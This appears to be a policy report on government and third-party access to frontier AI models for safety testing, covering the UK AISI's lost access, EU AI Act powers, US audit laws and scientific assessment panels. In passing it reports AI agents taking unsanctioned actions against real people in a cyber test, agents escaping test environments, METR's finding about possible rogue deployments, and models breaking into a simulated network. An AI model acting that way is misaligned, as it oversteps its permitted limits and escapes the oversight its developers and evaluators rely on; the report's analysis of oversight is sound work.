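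AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the main point that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". De Zoete added that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

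Anthropic gave no public reason, and Bloomberg reported that it gave AISI none either. American policy is a more likely cause than an accident at AISI, given the export controls in June, though nobody has confirmed it. In early August AISI disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* connects the accident with Mythos 5. Doubts about AISI's containment could explain why it lost access, but not why Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States.

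On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. One of Politico's two anonymous sources, a senior official, said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), published the next day, reported that neither company had responded to questions.

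The reported request would only have put AISI second in line, behind an American review, but that could have the same effect as a ban. AISI's documented testing periods for earlier Claude models ranged from three working days to eight days, so an American review of about a week could leave AISI no time to test before release unless the developer started earlier.

British ministers spent the following weeks lobbying, including at the UN General Assembly and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the talks aimed to "retain" access, while Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, called the outcome a reversal of American policy. Asked whether it would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's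 technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

His example came from Google, so it did not show that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in Politico's story, were sharing new models again. Better evidence about OpenAI came on 1 December, when AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled, which an outsider could not have run on the public versions. It is unclear how early AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra.

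| Claim | Who supports it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to nobody outside the United States at its release | AISI, relaying what Anthropic told it | Confirmed on the record; the reason is unknown |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US authorities test first | Anonymous sources, through Politico; Bloomberg published a similar report | Plausible, but no named official has confirmed it in these reports |
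| AISI lost access to new models more widely | Press reports | Ministers have never confirmed it, according to The Indian Express |
| AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October | Narayan, in a public speech | Confirmed |
| AISI later had OpenAI models without safeguards | AISI's published results | Confirmed; the date of access is unclear |

According to some accounts, AISI regained access after 17 days. That is exactly the time between Politico's story and The Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October, so the figure presumably comes from the dates of the news coverage. The actual interruption may have been shorter or longer, and for Mythos 5.1 it began at least three weeks before Politico's story.

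### What AISI could still do, and what it lost

Without developers' permission, AISI could still test open-weight models and the public versions of closed ones, build harder tests and improve its software. But it estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, so it would measure a new attack skill in them months after a closed model first had it. It could test the public versions of closed models sooner, but only with the safety filters on.

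Early warning is the most obvious loss. AISI's December results show what such a warning can contain, though these tests may have come after release. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with stronger defences than its earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with network access but no login details, and had to recover an encoded form of the main administrator's password for the research department. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

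The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless published advice alongside the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC told organisations to find and fix weaknesses within hours rather than days, and to keep services off the internet unless they needed to be there.

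Even a few days' notice can matter. Narayan said a central government service had cut the time it took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. With a warning a week before release, many fixes could now be nearly finished by launch, whereas the same warning would have come far too late for most fixes at the old speed. But a general warning about a model's skill does not identify which systems are weak, so defenders would still have to find them.

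AISI also lost its chance to influence a release. An evaluator that breaks a model's safeguards before launch can give the developer time to repair them, as AISI did with GPT-5.5. If it finds a flaw after launch, attackers may already be using it. AISI cannot order a repair or a delay in either case, but developers have more reason to listen before launch.

Losing access disrupts comparisons between companies for longer than the interruption lasts. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of testing, found that safeguards were improving but differed between companies, and that testers could get around them in every system, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Such comparisons need the same tests on similar versions of each model. If AISI cannot run Mythos 5.1 on Zero Energy, it cannot tell whether Anthropic's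 model is ahead of OpenAI's. The gaps are also unlikely to be random, because governments and companies are most likely to restrict the models with the most dangerous skills. A trend based on the remaining models would make progress look slower than it is.

### Why CAISI has a stronger position

CAISI, the American institute, also works through voluntary agreements, such as those Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists such agreements among the tasks the Commerce Department gave CAISI in 2025. Its other tasks included leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks and working closely with the defence department and the intelligence agencies. These ties presumably help when a test needs classified knowledge, for example about weapons.

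An American developer has more reason to cooperate with CAISI than with AISI, because the US government can restrict the developer's exports. An agreement with CAISI may be formally voluntary, but refusing one is riskier than refusing AISI. This helps explain how CAISI can get access first despite its small budget.

The same closeness to power raises doubts about CAISI's independence. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new mission, he said it would "evaluate and enhance US innovation". An agency that must promote an industry may hesitate to publish results that damage it. In October 2026, President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a White House-led "Super Intelligence Force". The force has 120 days to recommend how the federal government should respond to AI's risks and opportunities, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming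 SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The administration also planned to move three CAISI officials to the White House. This brings the testers closer to people with a political interest in the results, though it does not show that anyone has changed a finding.

Publication is a separate concern. CAISI has published detailed assessments of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, but these are all Chinese models, with American ones used for comparison. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has declined to publish its AI security framework and that prominent organisations on the left and right have asked for its release. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* argues that other governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments. A secret assessment might help protect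 American networks, but a bank in another country could not act on it and would get more use from AISI's public evaluation of Mythos.

AISI is not independent of politics either. It is a government body, and a minister announced the return of its access. It has also been slow to answer to Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), committee chair Liam Byrne complained that AISI had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when members were away.

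### Options for a country without frontier developers

Most countries have less to offer developers than Britain does. Australia's institute has A$29.9 million over four years and Canada's has C$50 million over five. Neither could afford to repeat all of AISI's work, so sharing the testing is an obvious first step.

Members of the international network of institutes, which governments agreed to form in May 2024, have some experience of testing together. In July 2025 they held a joint exercise on evaluating AI agents, which focused on leaks of sensitive information and on cyber security. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with AISI as its coordinator. Members have also tested specific models together. The British and American institutes did so in late 2024, before the models were released, and again in July 2026 with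 Kimi K3.

These exercises are good evidence that institutes can divide work and compare methods, but weak evidence that membership secures access. The developers agreed to the tests in 2024, and Kimi K3 was a Chinese model whose weights were about to become public. Neither case required one government to share a model that another wanted to keep to itself.

Sharing the test would be more realistic than sharing the model. AISI publishes its evaluation software, Inspect, and institutes in several countries, including the American one, already use it. AISI could therefore ask CAISI to run its tests on a restricted model and return the scores. This would restore some of the lost comparison, but AISI would have to trust CAISI's set-up and keep the test material private, and it could not explore surprising results.

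AISI's best bargaining tool is probably expertise that developers want. The institute offers skilled attackers and close ties to the NCSC, and it has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. This gives companies a reason beyond goodwill to invite it. But expertise helps little if a company wants to share a model and the company's own government objects.

Purchasing power is similarly limited. A government could refuse to buy any model its institute had not tested. That might work for an ordinary office assistant, but not for a model the developer will not sell abroad. Two British government pilots have used frontier AI to help find and address more than a thousand weaknesses in public services, so refusing the best models could also leave those services less secure.

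Some British MPs want the law to require access to models, rather than leaving it to developers' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The MPs want a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims and delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Keeping the two bodies separate makes sense, because developers may speak less openly to an institute that can punish them.

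Australia's government has announced that it will require frontier companies operating there to allow independent evaluation. A parliamentary committee suggested that companies training models elsewhere could comply through the network of institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). This would let smaller countries use the network's expertise, but both the requirement and the committee's recommendations still need legislation.

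A national law has the most force over companies that want to sell in that country. The EU already has legal powers over developers that serve its large market. A British rule for models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it there. If the US government ordered a company to withhold a model and the British government ordered it to hand the model over, the company would probably obey the US government or stay out of Britain.

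### Should AISI rely less on early access?

In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that AISI shift some of its effort away from testing before release. They credit this testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but argue that AISI can no longer count on privileged access. They want it to also develop strengths that no foreign government can take away.

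Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that test and check AI systems for customers. AISI would keep improving Inspect as a common tool and help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify firms that meet those requirements. They also want AISI to do more research on verification technology and on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

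They are right about the dependence. An institute whose main product can disappear after a request from another government should have other valuable work, and much of the work they suggest would continue if access were interrupted. Their argument is weaker where it assumes that AISI could reduce its early testing without damaging its other work. AISI's advice is valuable partly because its staff have worked with models that few other people have seen. If staff could study only open-weight models, the requirements they wrote for assurance firms might be several months out of date from the start.

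AISI's own warnings also complicate the proposal. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), published on 30 November, AISI's directors wrote, according to Inc. Russia, that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and that some models may never reach the public. Governments could therefore learn what AI can do only after a long delay. This is a serious criticism of tests in the last week before launch, but it is a reason to seek earlier and deeper access. Assurance firms that check products for customers would not see the internal models.

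AISI could also face a conflict of interest. The government has estimated that the British assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. If AISI had to help that industry grow, it might come under pressure to set requirements that British firms could easily meet. Separate certification would reduce this risk but not remove it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the role would require a political decision to widen AISI's mandate, and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

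The proposal works better as a backup for early testing than as a replacement. AISI can keep testing new models whenever developers allow it, while preparing for the next interruption. It could maintain a fixed set of tests that also work on public versions, and agree in advance with CAISI on running its tests on restricted models. It could also publish a list of the major models it did not receive, so readers of its trend reports would know which are missing.

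## What can the law compel developers to open?

The European Union has had a legal right of access to AI models since August 2026. Its AI Act requires developers to open their models to examiners they did not choose, and could serve as an example for the British MPs who want a similar right. American measures are weaker or have yet to start. Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors from 2028, California and Connecticut approve examiners without requiring anyone to use them, and the White House Accord has no legal force.

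Five questions help compare these measures: which developers must submit to an examination, who carries it out, what access the developer must give, what the public gets to read, and what happens if the developer refuses.

### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules.

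The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it can ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is false or incomplete.

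Article 92 of the EU AI Act covers access to the model itself. The AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface through which software sends queries to a model.

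That phrase let a developer argue that black-box access through an API was enough. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) largely rules out that argument. It lists access to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and permission to inspect and modify the system's state while the model is in use. Access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The provider must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging, which could otherwise reveal the test questions.

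In principle, this is more access than any developer has granted voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, excluded model architecture from METR's access, but an evaluator with the weights and source code could work it out. However, the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer could still object that a particular question does not require the weights.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object with reasons but cannot pick a replacement, which prevents it from choosing a lenient evaluator. METR and Apollo Research, which are among the most experienced candidates, both have agreements with OpenAI. The Commission may still appoint them because the regulation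 only requires it to take such contracts into account, though a strict reading could exclude them.

The public may learn little from this kind of evaluation. Article 92 does not require anyone to publish the results, and the experts must protect business secrets. METR has less access at Anthropic than the Commission could demand, but it can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal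 proceedings.

### How the Commission has used these powers

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The requests reportedly went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), a reach that voluntary evaluation has rarely had.

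Many of the requests concerned copyright and training data. Others covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* adds that the Commission asked what access companies give outside evaluators and how they follow up on the evaluators' recommendations. A regulator could use the replies to compare access across companies, though Article 91 does not require the Commission to publish them.

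Later requests concerned the summer's attacks by AI agents. The Commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

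This limits any power to request information, because a company cannot hand over facts it does not have. An evaluator with direct access to logs and models might find them, but the Commission seems not to have used its power to get such access yet. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* dates those replies to 24 November and adds that the Commission has imposed no penalty.

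The slow start is partly deliberate. The European Commission describes informal technical dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. Its public statements have been tougher, with a spokesman saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

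Staffing may also slow enforcement. Before the powers took effect, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Those 40 have to cover every provider in the EU market, so any deep evaluation would probably depend on outside experts.

### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

The Commission's power to examine models that companies use internally before release is important but unsettled. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market.

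A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a middle position. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission would therefore have authority over an escape only after it had happened, and an evaluator would have no legal right to check the containment beforehand.

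The Act can also be read more broadly. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the models' development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. If the courts accept this reading, the Commission could question a company about its tests without waiting for a model to escape. Until they rule, a developer has a plausible legal argument for refusing access to an unreleased model.

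### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of very capable models to evaluate them. The detailed terms on bringing in external experts are in Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Mätzler notes that companies that do not sign the Code must meet the same obligations in another way. Virkkunen simplified the legal position when telling reporters that the Act obliges developers of these models to use external experts to test them.

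Most of the relevant providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the Code. Under it, they should use independent external evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the full assessment, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

Signatories must give their evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code leaves "appropriate" vague. A company that allowed three days of testing would struggle to reconcile that with the figure of 20 business days. Withholding activations would be easier to defend, because the meaning of the relevant passage is disputed.

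Under the Code, the company chooses its evaluator, which it cannot do under Article 92. Breaking the Code carries no separate penalty, but the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine under the Act.

### American laws that require an audit

In July 2026, Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315, the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. California and New York already imposed transparency and reporting duties, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual audit as a significant step beyond them. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

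The Illinois law is clearer than the EU's about unreleased models. According to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, a company counts as a frontier developer once it begins training a frontier model, even if only part of its activity takes place in Illinois. Each large developer must publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework must address cybersecurity, third-party evaluations and risks from the internal use of models, among other subjects listed in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

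The auditor then checks whether the developer complied. Because the developer writes much of the standard itself, it could promise only a brief annual review of internal use and pass the audit by carrying one out.

The developer also hires its own auditor. The law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, according to Kalkar and colleagues, but it does not name a body to approve them. Presumably the audit fee does not count as a financial tie, since otherwise no auditor paid by the developer would qualify. Auditors in Gujarat who were paid by the factories they audited filed false reports, which is a reason to worry about this arrangement.

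The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by independent verification organisations (IVOs) licensed through the Commerce Department. CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. The schedule would be demanding, since evaluators would spend 22 weeks a year at each company if every assessment took as long as METR's 11-week study of research speed at Anthropic.

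A separate federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also have CAISI-licensed IVOs assess frontier models twice a year. It would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, and would override some state AI laws. If those included the Illinois law, developers might never face its audits. Neither federal proposal is binding yet.

### American laws that only approve examiners

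California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) that can demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Organisations that want to act as IVOs need the designation by 2028, but no developer has to hire an IVO. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

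Approval can still be useful, because a developer looking for an auditor for Illinois could choose a California IVO, and a court or insurer might give the IVO's findings more weight. But auditors don't have to register until a year after the Illinois audits begin, so the first audits may take place before developers have a complete list of registered auditors.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, gives companies an incentive to volunteer for assessment. The state can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against standards it sets, and a company that passes gets "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which would presumably help it show that it had taken reasonable care. The companies most confident of passing have the most reason to volunteer, so the results will probably provide little information about the riskiest systems. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs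 would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

| Instrument | Who must submit | Who examines | Access owed | What the public gets | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Providers the Commission selects | AI Office or experts it appoints | Documents, and model access up to employee level | No duty to publish results | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
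| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most advanced models, with exceptions | Evaluators the company chooses | "Appropriate" access, information and time | Summaries of company reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | No separate penalty, but relevant to fines under the Act |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | An auditor the developer hires | Access under the law's audit rules | Audit results under the law's publication rules | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
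| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Designated IVOs and registered auditors | None | Nothing unless a company opts in | None |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | Up to five approved IVOs | None | Nothing unless a company opts in | Loss of a possible legal advantage |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Very large frontier developers, if enacted | IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department | None yet | Nothing yet | None yet |
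| White House Accord | Nobody by law, though signatories made a promise | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No legal penalty |

The White House Accord covers some of the same companies as the federal bill, but it gives an evaluator no right to enter a company, see a model or publish a report. If a signatory refused access to every evaluator, critics could accuse it of breaking its word, but no court could order it to comply.

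### Could a developer afford to refuse?

The maximum EU fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Illinois could fine the same company at most $1 million for a first violation.

Suppose an honest examination would delay a product and cost the company 50 million in lost sales, treating dollars and euros as equal. Refusing the examination would still be profitable in Illinois, even if the company were certain to pay the penalty. Under the maximum EU fine, refusing would become unprofitable once the chance of having to pay exceeded about 8% (50 divided by 600).

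Companies have other reasons to comply. A lawsuit by the Illinois attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, would attract publicity and might worry customers and investors. But a company that expected a very damaging audit might still prefer to pay the fine.

### What platform data suggests about compelled access

The EU has more experience of forcing technology companies to open their data under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Article 40 lets researchers request data held by the largest platforms and search engines. According to Kalkar and colleagues, researchers have to show that their request is "necessary for, and proportionate to, the purposes of their research". The platform can ask for changes to the request and propose alternative data or means of access. For sensitive material, the law anticipates data vaults, where researchers can analyse the data with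 restrictions on copying it.

These rules help researchers because a company can no longer flatly refuse them access. It can still argue about the scope of that access, though, and the argument can take a long time. In December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. Old posts may still be useful after two years, but an AI evaluator who waited that long would get a model the developer had since replaced several times.

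This is only one contested case, and it concerned a right to public data rather than the stronger right to non-public data. Other requests may go more smoothly. But the case suggests that a legal right is much less useful in a field as fast-moving as AI unless someone can settle disputes quickly. The arbitration authority proposed by Kalkar and colleagues would make final and binding decisions, which could shorten such disputes.

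The AI Act also lacks an equivalent of the researchers' right. Only the Commission can demand access under Articles 91 and 92, and only experts it appoints can use it. METR or a university could not invoke either article to test its own theory about a model. Outsiders can report a suspicion through the AI Office's complaint and whistleblower channels, but they need the Commission's help to investigate it.

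### Is compulsion better than an invitation?

The strongest reason to compel access is that developers could no longer refuse it. A company cannot silently withdraw from an evaluation that the law requires, so published results would no longer come only from the companies that chose to stay. Evaluators would also have less reason to soften their findings for fear of not being invited back. Both benefits would be incomplete if the results stay confidential or if the developer hires its own auditor, as in Illinois.

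Critics of compulsion can reply that companies may stop sharing anything beyond the legal minimum. Employees who explain problems freely to an invited evaluator may be more guarded with a regulator that can fine their employer. The company could also have its lawyers submit every answer, as Article 91 permits. The Commission's preference for dialogue suggests that it also values cooperation.

So far there is little sign of such a retreat. Anthropic and OpenAI offered outside evaluators more access between September and November 2026, after the EU's powers had taken effect. This is weak evidence, because the Commission had sent only requests for information and the Illinois audits had not begun. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by treating the required access as a minimum and not rewarding companies that merely meet it. Connecticut's legal advantage for verified companies should therefore depend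 on a demanding assessment.

Jurisdiction is a harder limit. The EU, like Britain, has little power over a model that the developer keeps out of its market, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 at launch. Illinois law covers companies active in the state but exempts those with revenue of $500 million or less from its audits, even if they train very capable models. Politics may narrow the EU's reach further. Bloomberg notes that the planned investigations could raise tensions with Washington, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

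Compulsory audits also need standards that mostly do not exist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, which do one kind of task. Such standards typically start from a system's intended use. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and its abilities change with the prompts and tools people give it, so an auditor cannot list and check every use. The paper also finds little stable scientific agreement on how to manage these risks. Kalkar and colleagues report that many of the American bills acknowledge the lack of standards and rely on existing guidance instead.

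Without a sound standard, an auditor would be certifying little more than its own opinion, which is a good reason not to require certificates of safety yet. The lack of a standard is a weaker objection to compulsory access. The Commission can investigate a systemic risk under Article 92 without a pass-or-fail threshold, and evaluators can report what they tested, what they found and what they could not determine. Laws could require such reports now and add pass-or-fail rules once researchers can measure the risks reliably.

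## How do AI evaluations compare with international and regional scientific assessments?

An evaluator's report usually covers a few models over a few weeks. A government deciding on a policy also needs an overall assessment of all such reports, together with incidents and academic studies. Scientific assessment panels provide this. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988. Its members are governments, and it does no climate research of its own.

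### How the IPCC reaches a finding

Under the rules in IPCC (2013), a scoping meeting of experts drafts an outline for a report. The member governments then decide whether they want the report, and agree on its scope, timetable and budget. So before the scientists start writing the report, governments have already influenced which questions it will answer.

Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors, but a bureau chooses them. The bureau is a small committee of experts whom the governments elect. It must aim for a range of scientific views, regions and experience, and normally includes at least two authors from developing countries. According to Hicks and Ward, the 2013 volume on the physical science of climate change had 209 lead authors. Together with its 50 review editors, they came from 39 countries, and over 600 other people contributed to the text.

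The authors then review the literature. They rely mainly on peer-reviewed papers, but may use unpublished material if they can justify it and reviewers can read it. A weak source led the IPCC to claim in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from an environmental group's report and had no sound scientific basis. The IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review its procedures, and made several improvements as a result.

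Experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft of an IPCC report. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on the second draft. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who did not write it and who oversee how the authors respond to comments. If significant scientific differences remain, the review editors must ensure that an annex describes them, according to IPCC (2024). After governments accept the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

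Authors also have to express their certainty in a standard way. They rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the strength of the evidence and how far the studies agree. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
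| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |

The IPCC's standard likelihood terms let readers follow a conclusion from one report to the next. In 2001 the IPCC called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 "very likely". In 2013 it called it "extremely likely" that human influence was the main cause. AI evaluators have no common scale. METR concluded in May 2026 that agents "plausibly" had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but readers cannot tell whether another evaluator would use "plausibly" for a 20% or a 70% chance.

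An IPCC report takes years to produce. For its special report on climate change and cities, the IPCC adopted a timetable that put the authors' first meeting in March 2025 and final approval in March 2027.

### What line-by-line approval costs and buys

Governments "accept" the long chapters of an assessment, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating the wording. They "approve" the short summary for policymakers only after their delegates meet with the lead authors for about a week and agree on every line. A single government can hold up a sentence by objecting to it, and the authors can reject wording that the chapters do not support.

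This gives governments more power to remove a true statement than to insert a false one. In Berlin in April 2014, they deleted figures showing greenhouse gas emissions by countries' income group from a summary, because some feared the grouping would affect who had to cut emissions. The material stayed in the underlying report, so anyone could compare the two texts and see what the governments had removed. Readers can't make that comparison when a company redacts evidence from an evaluator's only public report.

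After approval, authors may also have to change the chapters to keep them consistent with the summary, but the IPCC (2024) limits substantive changes to that purpose and identifies them in writing.

Having governments approve every sentence causes delay and omissions, but it also makes the text hard for them to disown. A delegation that agreed to the text in March can hardly call the science unsettled at negotiations in November. That is valuable when nearly 200 countries must act on the same facts, but it would be much less useful for a warning about a model that its developer plans to release next week.

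### Three panels for AI

The International AI Safety Report uses a faster procedure. Attendees at the Bletchley Park summit requested the report, and 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the first full edition on 29 January 2025. National representatives on the advisory panel could comment, but the writers had full discretion over the content, and no government approved the text line by line. A shorter update on reasoning models followed in October 2025, and a second full edition in February 2026.

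Even this pace was too slow to keep up with the evidence. The writers finished the first edition on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced early test results for its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models on several difficult benchmarks. Bengio added a note to the report warning that progress might stay rapid or speed up. In under eight weeks, before anyone outside could read it, the report had become out of date on one of its main subjects.

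The UN panel has a broader mandate and a more formal basis. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reports that the General Assembly founded the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. It must publish a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not recommend particular policies, and it may not study military uses of AI.

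The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared on 1 July, about three months after the panel's first meeting. The members met in person for three days and held more than 60 meetings online. They describe the result as a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Wider consultation with outside experts was to follow, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The preliminary report is therefore closer to an expert statement than to an IPCC assessment, which goes through two rounds of review before publication.

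The preliminary report is most useful where it combines kinds of evidence that no single evaluator collects. For example, it compares American data, which indicate that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% relative to others, with Danish data, which indicate almost no effect. It also describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, that rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis". An evaluator testing an American model in English for dangerous cyber skills would not detect employment effects or translation errors like these.

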